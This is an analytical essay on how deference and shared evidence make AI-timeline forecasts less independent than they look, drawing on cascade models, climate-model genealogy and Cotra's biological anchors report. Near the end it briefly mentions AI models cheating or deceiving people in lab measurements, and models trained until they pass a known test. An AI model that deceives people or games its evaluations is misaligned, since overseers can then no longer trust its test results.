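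In the second case, Jessie's agreement is still some evidence that Alex passed on the report correctly, but it can't make the report itself more reliable.

The six-point difference grows as more friends agree. The example's figures imply that each friend passes on a report correctly 80% of the time. If so, ten friends who agree after reading ten separate reports would justify more than 99.9% confidence. Ten friends who all read the same report could never justify more than 80%, because the report is right only 80% of the time. Someone who confuses the two cases might be almost certain of a storm when they should allow a one in five chance of a dry day.

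Sources can depend on each other because they use the same evidence, because they have talked, or because they have similar backgrounds. The experiments that Pilditch and colleagues review suggest that people often overlook shared evidence but are better at allowing for shared backgrounds. People who forecast AI are linked in all three ways. Most read the same METR charts, many comment on each other's drafts, and a large share learned to think about the subject on the same few forums.

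People who all ignore the same critics will also tend to miss the same objections. A commenter on Clarke's post cited Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that deep learning can't lead to AGI. If nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people might even treat his doubts as evidence that AGI is closer. The commenter thought the community also ignores whole fields, including mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology.

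Dependence doesn't always weaken evidence. If an instrument might be broken, several identical readings from it suggest that it isn't just producing noise, and they can sometimes be worth more than a matching reading from a second instrument. Similarly, consistent answers to differently worded questions suggest that a forecaster isn't just answering at random. AI Impacts' respondents were inconsistent as a group, because their pooled date for automating all occupations was decades later than their pooled date for automating all tasks.

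### How many opinions a crowd contains

Statisticians can express this loss of information as an effective number of opinions. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average of their forecasts is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

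effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If each forecaster's error has variance v, the average of m independent forecasts has error variance v/m, and the average of n correlated forecasts has error variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the formula for the effective number.

With 20 forecasters and a correlation (r) of 0.5, the effective number of forecasters is 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case.

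| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such ceilings in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, ten similar experts may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones. In the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.44.

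The relevant correlation, r, is between forecasters' errors. Two forecasters can agree because they are both right, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. For AI timelines, r is hard to measure because nobody will know the errors in today's forecasts for 2040 until much later.

Benjamin Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute checked the records of groups that had made short-range forecasts, and most had underestimated AI progress. This suggests that people's errors may match closely. But those misses may all reflect a single surprise, so they are weak evidence about how closely errors will match over the next 15 years.

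Correlated errors also make a group look more certain than it should. Suppose 20 forecasters are each typically off by 10 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Because they tend to be wrong in the same direction, their forecasts will typically differ from the group's average by only about 7 years. A reader who assumed the forecasters were independent would conclude that this average was typically within 1.6 years of the truth, when it is typically off by 7.2 years.

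This should affect whom a reader consults next. Adding 20 more people like the original 20 forecasters raises the effective number from 1.90 to 1.95. Adding one equally accurate forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises it to 2.9. To get the full benefit, the reader has to give that forecaster about a third of the total weight, but a simple average of all 21 people would give them less than 5%.

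A dissenting forecast from a separate organisation may deserve more attention than its share of the head count. FutureSearch (2025) says it helped write the timeline forecast for AI 2027 and expected "superhuman coders" to take about three times as long as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected. Working on the same forecast may have made FutureSearch less independent than an outsider, but the size of the disagreement suggests it wasn't just copying the other forecasters.

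### How a herd forms

The formula doesn't explain why people's errors become correlated. One possible cause is an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy those before them, so their own evidence never reaches the group. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in.

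Suppose donors decide one at a time whether to support a new research programme. The programme is equally likely to be good or bad. Each donor has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier donors' choices but not their clues.

The first donor follows their own clue. If the second donor's clue points the same way, they make the same choice. If it points the other way, the two clues cancel out and the second donor tosses a coin. If both support the programme, the third donor should support it too, even with a clue against it, because the two earlier choices outweigh a single clue. The third donor's choice therefore reveals nothing about their own clue, so the fourth donor is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that.

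If the programme is good, the first two donors both support it with a probability of

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595

and both reject it with a probability of

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195

Otherwise they split, their choices cancel out, and the process starts again with the third donor. The chance that the herd ends up wrong is therefore 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. The chance is the same if the programme is bad.

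A herd of any size is thus right about 75% of the time, only slightly better than one donor alone. If the donors had instead voted according to their own clues, the majority would have been right 92% of the time with 11 donors and more than 99.99% of the time with 101. Herds also form quickly. The chance that ten donors choose without starting one is about 0.04%.

If the best-informed person goes first, the second person copies them, and the herd is exactly as reliable as that one expert. Everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first person knew slightly less than the others, because the second person would then use their own clue. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that society might do best if the least-informed people chose first, but they find it hard to see how that order would come about. Shared models of AI progress usually come from well-informed people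 who publish early, and that order loses the most information.

However, the herds in this model rest on the clues of only one or two people, so even a little public evidence can break them. When each private clue is right 75% of the time and nobody publishes anything, the thousandth person joins a correct herd 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one similar clue per thousand people becomes public, and to 98% with an average of ten. New benchmark results and METR's measurements may break herds in AI forecasting in the same way, as long as people use them to question the consensus.

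The model assumes that everyone understands how little information the herd contains. A bystander with no clue of their own who sees a thousand donors supporting the programme should be only about 75% confident that it is good. Someone who mistook 20 of those choices for separate clues would be practically certain. This is Clarke's worry about people holding timelines too firmly. Such mistakes could make real herds harder to break than the ones in the model.

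The cascade model fits yes-or-no choices better than timelines. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that people who can choose from a continuous range generally settle on the right answer. A forecaster who moves from 2035 to 2034 reveals a little of their own evidence, which a donor who follows the herd does not. Cascades are therefore a bigger danger when people act on timelines, for example by funding a project or leaving a job, or when they describe their views only as "short" or "long".

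*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of 30 years of research on copying, says that watching others can lead a group to combine its information efficiently or can stop it from learning at all.

### What climate scientists found when they counted

Climate scientists have a similar problem, and they can measure it because they can compare their models with observations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, based most of the projections in its 2007 report on simple averages of about two dozen models. Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, asked how many independent models the collection contained.

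Pennell and Reichler compared 24 climate models' simulations with the observed climate of 1979 to 1999. For each model, they mapped the errors in 35 quantities, such as rainfall and surface temperature. They then removed the error pattern common to all the models and checked how similar the remaining errors were. By one method the 24 models counted as about 9 independent ones, and by another as about 7.5. With the common pattern left in, the second method gave only three or four. They estimated that a 25th model would add between 1% and 1.5% more information, compared with about 4% if the models were independent.

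Even the lowest of these figures is probably too high for someone who simply averages the models. If the errors of every pair of models had the same correlation r, the second method would give n / (1 + (n − 1)r²) for n models. With 24 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 3.6, while the formula for averages gives 1.9.

Most of the overlap was between models from different research centres, which had presumably made similar simplifications. Multiple versions of the same model from one centre could explain only a little of it. When Pennell and Reichler removed six models that closely resembled others, the effective number rose by less than 10%. AI forecasters who work for different organisations may likewise be less independent than they look.

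*Climate model genealogy* (2013), by Reto Knutti and colleagues, found that most models in the new generation were close descendants of earlier ones and that some also shared ideas and code. The paper says this dependence "largely goes unnoticed". It also found that the new models matched observations better and the worst of the old ones had disappeared, so the models had inherited improvements as well as errors.

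Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the code ancestry of 167 climate models. Modellers often copy an existing program and develop it under a new name, and outsiders may then mistake it for an independent model. Similarly, someone who puts their own numbers into the biological anchors framework gets a date that is not fully independent of Cotra's forecast.

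Kuma and colleagues gave less weight to models that were closely related to others, and in some cases this changed the averages substantially. But this can discard good information if two models are similar because both are close to the truth, or because their makers chose the same code for its quality. Using one model from each institute also has problems, because some institutes have several very different models, while other institutes share code with each other.

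A reader who gives one vote to each of Clarke's clusters could make the same mistakes. Cotra and Christiano might agree because they made the same error or because they both found a good argument. The reader can't tell which from their dates alone and has to look at how each of them reached their view.

### Borrowed numbers in one forecast

The AI Futures Project's timelines update of August 2026 is a useful example because it is unusually open about where its numbers came from. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that AI's benefit to programmers was doubling about every 3.5 months, after a correction for one model that was ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo assumed 5 months instead, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the benefit was growing more slowly. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, the longer doubling time raises the wait for the Automated Coder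 from about 15 months to 21.

Kokotajlo also used a private estimate of Greenblatt's when deciding how much AI speeds up programmers today. Brendan Halstead, the project's third forecaster, mentions Greenblatt's ideas about why progress in 2026 might be above the trend. Lifland and Halstead both took the same unpublished study into account when they estimated how quickly AI is getting better at choosing research experiments. A reader who treats the three forecasts as independent counts some of this evidence more than once.

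Suppose, for example, that Lifland and Greenblatt had both favoured a doubling time of 6.5 months, and that Kokotajlo's independent impression was 3.5 months but he moved halfway towards them, to 5. The average of the three independent impressions would be 5.5 months, but the average of the three published figures would be 6, because Lifland's and Greenblatt's views would count twice, once in their own figures and again through Kokotajlo's.

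Kokotajlo may well have made his forecast more accurate by listening to them. He also said that he had listened to them, which lets readers correct for their influence. Few people who quote timelines give as much detail.

It is harder to interpret the agreement in the update between the project's three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive. The methods use the speed-up of programmers, the revenue of AI companies and METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of the tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo was struck that they gave him basically the same answer "independently", and he became slightly more confident as a result. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the dates, so he couldn't have adjusted them to make the results match.

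However, all the guesses came from one person with one general sense of how fast AI is moving. Someone who expects rapid progress will probably choose inputs that imply it for any method. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had also looked at the simple model's results before he chose his inputs for the speed-up method.

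The methods also share most of their structure. Each estimates how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in software) the Automated Coder would need. The same underlying model then calculates when AI companies will have that much. If the model is wrong about how fast effective compute is growing, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

If the errors in the three methods had a correlation of 0.7, they would count as only 1.25 independent methods. Their agreement seems to justify a slight increase in confidence, because they could have disagreed, which would have revealed a problem. But it mostly shows that Kokotajlo's guesses are consistent with each other. Agreement between inputs chosen by three people who hadn't discussed them would be much better evidence about the date. The individual methods are also open to doubt. A reader on the AI Futures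 Project's blog trusted the revenue method least, because much of the industry's income in 2026 came from pilot projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers.

The three forecasters still disagree. When a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates weren't getting any closer, a member of the project replied that this was a growing source of "angst" and that they should discuss it more. Another reader preferred that forecasters keep a variety of views, without pressure to conform. Discussion could expose a mistake, but if the forecasters talk until they agree, the public will have fewer separate opinions to learn from. Publishing first and discussing afterwards is probably best. The project partly does this already by giving each forecaster's dates separately.

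The AI Futures Project (2026) published another update on 10 November, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### Saying where an opinion came from

Clarke suggests that people say whom they are deferring to and how, and ask others to do the same. Instead of "median 2040", someone might say that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question the most. They might also say that they have no view of their own and don't know whom to trust. A listener who hears the same date from five people can then find out whether all five got it from Cotra.

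TsviBT's *tools for deferring gracefully* recommends passing on the source along with the claim, partly so that others can discard the claim if the source turns out to be bad. For example, if someone says "A METR study found that AI makes programmers about 10% faster" instead of just "AI makes programmers about 10% faster", a well-informed listener can recall that METR itself thought the figure was too low.

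TsviBT also suggests separating one's own contribution from the borrowed part. A person might say, "All the experts whose writing makes sense to me think alignment is hard, but I haven't tried to solve it myself." The listener then knows that the speaker is contributing only a judgement about whose writing makes sense. Similarly, people who change their probability after hearing others' opinions should report the original figure too.

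The cascade model supports this last suggestion. If the donors could see each other's clues as well as their choices, a mistaken herd could not last, because enough contrary clues would eventually outweigh the early ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues also point out that it may help to hide early choices until several people have chosen, much as Estimize did with its blind earnings forecasts.

People can sometimes replace a borrowed claim with a weaker one that they can defend without deferring and that still supports their conclusion, as TsviBT recommends. For example, a donor who wants to fund AI safety work soon may only need to believe that there is a substantial chance of AGI within 15 years, rather than that it will arrive by 2030. The weaker claim is easier to defend without relying on a particular forecaster.

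People who have to defer to an expert can say what would make them stop. For example, someone who can't evaluate a technical argument about AI might stop deferring to an expert after learning that several of the expert's confident predictions had failed.

These habits can't remove all the double counting. Naming a source doesn't show whether that source borrowed the opinion from someone else. Pilditch and colleagues illustrate this by adding a third friend, Danny, to their thunderstorm example. Danny has talked to Alex and Jessie, and you hear only from Danny. To decide how much weight to give Danny's opinion, you need to know whether Alex and Jessie read the same weather report and, if they did, how well Danny allowed for it. A Bayesian network, the standard method for such calculations, can't work out the right adjustment for you, because you have to specify how Danny combines the two opinions.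 In a large community, people rarely even know who has talked to whom.

Reporting one's views honestly can also have disadvantages. One of TsviBT's former students replied that people may know they are deferring, dislike it, and do it anyway because their friends and grantmakers reward it. In the student's experience, openly refusing to defer is a good way "to paint a target on your back". Dissenters, unlike people who agree with the consensus, have to be ready to explain their whole argument from scratch to anyone who asks.

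TsviBT has mentored many newcomers to the field. At workshops, the newcomers would ask established researchers what was important and what to work on. He admits he never found a way to make them see that they were picking up a consensus to defer to, or why that mattered.

Private surveys avoid some of these problems, because respondents don't have to defend their answers. Clarke's survey recorded whom people named but not how much those people had changed their views. One of his readers suggested asking effective altruists how probable they think some claim about AI is, showing them another person's estimate, and then asking again. If the survey also varied whether the other person was an expert or a layperson, it would show how much of the change was due to that person's reputation.

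## Borrowing a calculation: the biological anchors report

Deferring to a calculation gives people more choice than deferring to a forecaster, from whom they can borrow only beliefs. They can accept the calculation's structure, meaning which quantities matter and how they combine, and put in their own numbers. They can accept both the structure and the numbers, or they can ignore the working and take only the answer.

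People who borrow the structure of a calculation can update the result when an input turns out to be wrong, but they also adopt its omissions, which are harder to notice than a wrong number.

The "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020, is a good test case. It made her one of the two most common answers in Clarke's 2022 survey. She released it on LessWrong in *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), warning that the numbers were still "in flux" and that the conclusions weren't Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She also asked readers not to post the key charts alone on social media. The draft was over 200 pages long with its appendices, and Epoch AI thought that few people had read it in full. Many of those who quoted its date had therefore probably borrowed it without working through the calculation.

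### From a brain to a date

Cotra asked when an AI project could first afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single model whose copies would amount to transformative AI. She counted AI as transformative only if it made the world economy grow ten times as fast. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP.

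The calculation starts with an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy analyst, that a human brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the middle of that range. A brain has about 10^15 connections between neurons, each connection fires about once a second, and each firing counts as roughly one FLOP. Cotra then compared human inventions with their natural equivalents, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. The natural versions usually performed better, so she assumed that an AI would need ten times as much computation as a brain, or 10^16 FLOP per second.

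Training such a model takes far more computation than running it. Cotra assumed that it would have about 10^15 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 10^11 for GPT-3. Extrapolating from existing models gave her roughly this:

training FLOP = 10^30 × H

H is the "horizon", the number of seconds of experience, at a human pace, needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The horizon is about a second for playing a slot machine and might be ten years for founding a company. Nobody knew which horizon a transformative model would need, so Cotra used three ranges. The medium range runs from about 17 minutes to 12 days. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, and using that value for H gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

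Cotra also tried three different comparisons. The lifetime anchor treats childhood as training. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for the roughly 10^9 seconds of growing up uses 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what GPT-3's training needed. Cotra thought this far too low and raised her median to 10^28 FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. It assumes 10^20 animals alive at a time, each performing 10^5 FLOP per second, for 10^16 seconds. This treats every animal as a nematode worm, because the others add little to the total. The genome anchor assumes that an AI needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but needs a very long horizon to train them.

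The table gives Cotra's main inputs. The weights are from Epoch AI's summary, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) quotes the other figures from her report.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight | Better algorithms halve this every | Most that algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
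| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. People who rely on summaries may get slightly different inputs. Astral Codex Ten swaps the weights of the short and long horizons, giving 20% to the short and 15% to the long, and Epoch AI gives their medians as 10^32 and 10^37, respectively.

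Cotra based the algorithm column mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown. They found that matching the best image-recognition program of 2012 took 44 times less computation by 2019, a halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody could yet test one, whereas researchers can directly improve their results on a narrow test.

The rest of the calculation covers the price of computation and spending on training runs. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and that amount to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output.

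Combining the anchors gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She thought the early probabilities were probably too high, because obstacles such as regulation might get in the way, and the later ones too low, because researchers would probably find other ways to develop transformative AI.

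In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) said that these results had been close to her all-things-considered view. She then moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She gave three main reasons: a lower bar for what counts as transformative, a higher chance that short-horizon training would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. Anyone who still cited 2050 in deference to her was using an estimate she had since revised. Part of the revision, though, came from a change in the question, because the lower bar made the milestone easier to reach.

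### How far one input moves the answer

The medium-horizon anchor is simple enough to work through by hand. It starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020. Halving every two years, it reaches the thousandfold limit in 2040, at 3 × 10^31. In 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is too little by a factor of 75,000, or about 16.2 doublings. Rising budgets and falling prices together supply 1/2 + 1/2.5 = 0.9 doublings a year, so the model becomes affordable 18 years later, in 2043. (The ceiling on spending would add up to a year.)

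Suppose a user thinks that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. If they enter that rate, the forecast date stays at 2043. Algorithms reach the thousandfold limit in 2026 instead of 2040, but spending still isn't high enough until 2043. If the user also removes the limit, the date moves to 2032.

A user who changed only the rate might conclude that algorithms hardly matter, without knowing that Cotra's limit had produced the result.

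The horizon matters too. Someone who is convinced that short horizons are enough, and who leaves everything else alone, gets 2035.

In 2022, Astral Codex Ten reports, Alexander gave the lifetime anchor more weight, cut the spending ceiling to 0.1% of output, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up the progress of algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of these changes made the date earlier and others made it later. Exponential growth also makes the date less sensitive to large errors. At the medium anchor's rates, and before any limits apply, a tenfold error in the computation needed moves the date by only 2.4 years.

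This helps to explain why four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050 despite disagreeing enormously about the computation required. That agreement made Alexander nervous, and it is weak evidence that any of the anchors is right.

### Whether brains are any guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the approach was fundamentally mistaken. Astral Codex Ten quotes at length from his December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. In 1988, the AI scientist Hans Moravec used the brain's computing power to predict human-level AI by 2010. In 2008, computers reached the power he had projected, but human-level AI didn't follow.

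Cotra could reply that Moravec had left out the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky thought the mistake was more basic, because Moravec knew neither how brains use computation nor how a future AI would. He pointed out that although a brain runs on about 20 watts, nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw that much power.

He also checked Cotra's treatment of algorithms against the past. Her rates imply that methods became about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, the methods of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 if given 50 times as much computing power. He found this absurd because new ideas had allowed AI to do things that the old methods couldn't do at any realistic scale.

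These arguments are stronger evidence that the estimate was unreliable than that it was too early or too late. Yudkowsky thought the estimated date was too late, because some new approach would probably need less computation. But a new approach could also need more, as deep learning did compared with what Moravec had imagined. Yudkowsky answered that training would become less like evolution and more like childhood, which is itself a biological comparison.

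He added that forecasters tend to predict AI about 30 years ahead, regardless of when they are writing, and Cotra's median was 32 years ahead. Matthew Barnett tested this pattern on a collection of past predictions. It fitted badly until he removed every predicted date after 2100, which left a median of 25 years ahead.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, addressed the comparison with electrical power in his reply. He would also want a forecast based on power if AI had improved steadily as it used more power and had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. In his view, of the two, only computation had that kind of record. He also saw little reason to be confident that a new paradigm would take over by 2040, since deep learning had led the field for nearly a decade.

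That defends computation as a useful measure, but it doesn't show that the brain gives the right amount. Karnofsky said he used the report as a tool for analysis, not as the source of his probabilities. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), he called Cotra's method the best available for a "best guess". He thought its dates were more likely to be too late than too early, but he still kept his own best guesses close to them because he preferred to be cautious about such a dramatic claim.

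In 2022, Alexander gave the report some weight. Natural and artificial devices usually seemed to differ in efficiency by only a few orders of magnitude, and he was impressed by Carl Shulman's argument that researchers tend to find the algorithms once they have the computing power. But the report's predicted date fell between two forecasts he already relied on, so it barely changed his mind. He didn't move towards Yudkowsky's view either, because Yudkowsky had published no probabilities, and Alexander compared that view to a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it.

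### Kokotajlo's answer of 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo was much more enthusiastic. Commenting on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he called Cotra's report the best thing written on the subject and compared it to a climate model. He thought everyone should start from her structure and change the inputs, rather than average its date with dates from other methods. He thought even someone who saw data, not computing power, as the bottleneck could do this.

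In December 2025, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Kokotajlo recalled doing this himself. He had gone through the spreadsheet, changed each input to what he thought was right, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and then looked for inputs to match it. Kokotajlo answered that, as far as he could tell, working with the model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse. He agreed that people often fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own intuitions still played a central part.

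The biological anchors framework can return 2030 or 2050 depending on the inputs, so it isn't evidence for either date. Someone who enters optimistic inputs and gets 2030 shouldn't say that "biological anchors" supports 2030. If one user reports 2030 and another reports 2050, a listener learns only that they chose different inputs.

But people who use the framework do have to say what they disagree about. Kokotajlo commented early on that Cotra had probably set the requirement too high, and that he worried it would fall faster than she projected. Researchers could check the second claim within a few years, and it turned out to be right. If he had given only the date 2030, nobody could have checked his forecast until then.

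Users can guard against choosing inputs to get the date they want by writing the inputs down before they see the date, as Kokotajlo did for the AI Futures Project's 2026 update. They can also keep the report's structure without its most controversial part, the comparison to brains. The AI Futures Project did this when it originally used METR's measurements to set the effective compute needed. One commenter thought the project's model had so little in common with Cotra's that Kokotajlo was wrong to credit her.

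### The dispute over what Open Philanthropy believed

In his post, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around it, especially those in Oxford, of having held two badly mistaken views, that the median time to AGI was 30 years or more and that the chance of utter ruin was 10% or less. He said these views had controlled funding and that the foundation had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the outlook that would decide whether his institute, MIRI, got money.

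He invited people to prove him wrong but set a demanding standard. They would have to show that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had controlled substantial funding, or had the foundation's reputation behind them, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and not just that the foundation had tolerated internal dissent.

Several replies accepted part of the history. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that "30 years" and "10%" were fair summaries of Open Philanthropy's position around 2020, but thought the figures had little effect on grants for technical research. The researcher's reason was that people usually plan for the cases in which AI arrives soon and is dangerous, because they have the most influence there. Buck Shlegeris had the impression that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had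 gone to work aimed at such cases.

Karnofsky, who oversaw the work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, said his probabilities in 2021 were at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. By the time of his reply, he was above 50% for about 2031. He accepted that the old figures might count as bad timelines, but not that they had led to bad decisions. He said he had spent much of his time asking what the foundation should do if AI were ten, five or three years away. The people with the shortest timelines had mostly wanted the foundation to spend faster on alignment research and do less on policy, which he thought would often have been worse.

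These recollections come from people defending their own work or their colleagues', except for Yudkowsky's, which come from an outsider whose institute wanted more money. Karnofsky's 2016 essay is better evidence, because he couldn't have written it to suit the later argument. Shlegeris quoted a passage in which Karnofsky put the chance of AI this advanced by 2036 above 10% and said that this probability was important to giving the cause such high priority. So the possibility of early AI did influence spending. It is much harder to know what the foundation would have done if its median had been 15 years.

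Yudkowsky had already said that he wouldn't accept a publicly stated probability of 10% as a defence. He imagined a sinking ship on which a passenger in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that it will sink as early as next week, just as others start heading for the lifeboats.

The claim that Cotra's estimate crowded out better ones is hard to test. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI said that many people did defer to Open Philanthropy, but mostly because they thought its staff were good thinkers, and that rationalists deferred to Yudkowsky for the same reason. Open Philanthropy staff had refused to tell the center's researchers their views on one question, to avoid influencing them.

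Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but didn't want to say so publicly, in case they encouraged others to start building AI. If this was common, Cotra's estimate could have crowded out shorter ones without anyone suppressing them, because only hers was public.

Yudkowsky's description of Oxford looks wrong for at least one group. In a 2017 exercise at the university's Future of Humanity Institute, six of the eight medians were 2035 or earlier.

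Yudkowsky also suspected that superforecasters who worked for Open Philanthropy had given it the low estimates it wanted. A commenter replied that in 2022 superforecasters had expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025, so they would have given much higher figures if they had been trying to please the foundation. Yudkowsky said he should now think it somewhat more likely that they had made an honest mistake.

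### The record by 2026

In February 2026 Alexander, who had by then helped write AI 2027, returned to Cotra's report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* on Astral Codex Ten. He credits her with getting most of the difficult things right. AI improved mainly because companies used more computing power. Spending and hardware prices stayed close to her projections, which few people would have guessed in 2020, and no new paradigm made her measure of progress useless.

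Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress. She assumed algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the figure was about 200% in Epoch AI's later data. In 2025 John Crox found the same problem in Tom Davidson's successor to her model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. In both models effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, but the actual growth was 10.7-fold. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gave 2030.

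Alexander estimates that AGI is about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute away. That would take 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year and 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 8.3-fold annual growth and 13 years, so this correction accounts for most of the difference.

The limits on algorithmic progress in Cotra's report would also have been a problem, so Alexander is slightly too kind to it when he concludes that a single bad estimate can ruin a whole project. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they reach a 100-fold limit by 2024 and even the 100,000-fold limit by about 2030. A user in 2020 who had known the right rate would still have needed to question the limits.

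Cotra told readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Hernandez and Brown had measured progress on a task that was already easy, and later work showed that efficiency improves much faster on harder ones. In the 2021 debate, Paul Christiano had noticed something similar about chess programs. Better software looked much less important than better hardware for reaching the 1995 standard of play, but much more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old programs couldn't make use of modern computing power.

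Some critics came close to finding the error. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs. He thought the most important was the continued fall in hardware prices, which turned out not to be the problem. But he also pointed out that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. He also objected that she had used single values for inputs such as this one instead of ranges. That made the model overconfident and left less than a 10% chance for dates as early as the current median.

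There may also be a problem with the structure. Cotra estimated how far the AI of 2020 fell short of the brain partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they can't have measured the state of AI in 2020. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this. If Schneider-Joseph is right, the anchors may have landed in a plausible range partly by luck, a possibility Alexander had already left open.

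Nobody can yet check the report's forecast against the outcome, because no AI has made the world economy grow ten times as fast. Alexander judges Cotra's date against what forecasters now expect. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post still expects the event she defined around 2045. If that commenter is right, her original median will have been closer than many of the forecasts that replaced it. A corrected version of her model gives 2030, which is close to current forecasts, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because at least one forecaster, Kokotajlo, says he built on her report.

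## Borrowing an estimate of how hard safety is

Critics could find Cotra's mistake about algorithms within a few years because researchers kept measuring how fast algorithms improved. Someone who borrows an estimate of how hard it will be to make AI safe can't count on similar measurements to expose its mistakes. People who forecast dates can extend trends in spending, chip prices and METR's time horizons, but nobody has a comparable trend for difficulty. Laboratories measure how often their models cheat or deceive people, but those results are about present models, and a company can train a model until it passes a known test.

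Forecasts of dates can also be tested before the date arrives. If AI is going to do all coding by 2030, it should be doing a large share of it by 2028. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe offer almost no such tests. Suppose an optimist put the chance of an AI catastrophe during 2026 at 0.1% and a pessimist put it at 2%. A year without one would favour the optimist by only 0.999 to 0.98, or about 1.02 to 1, however much the two disagree about the rest of the century.

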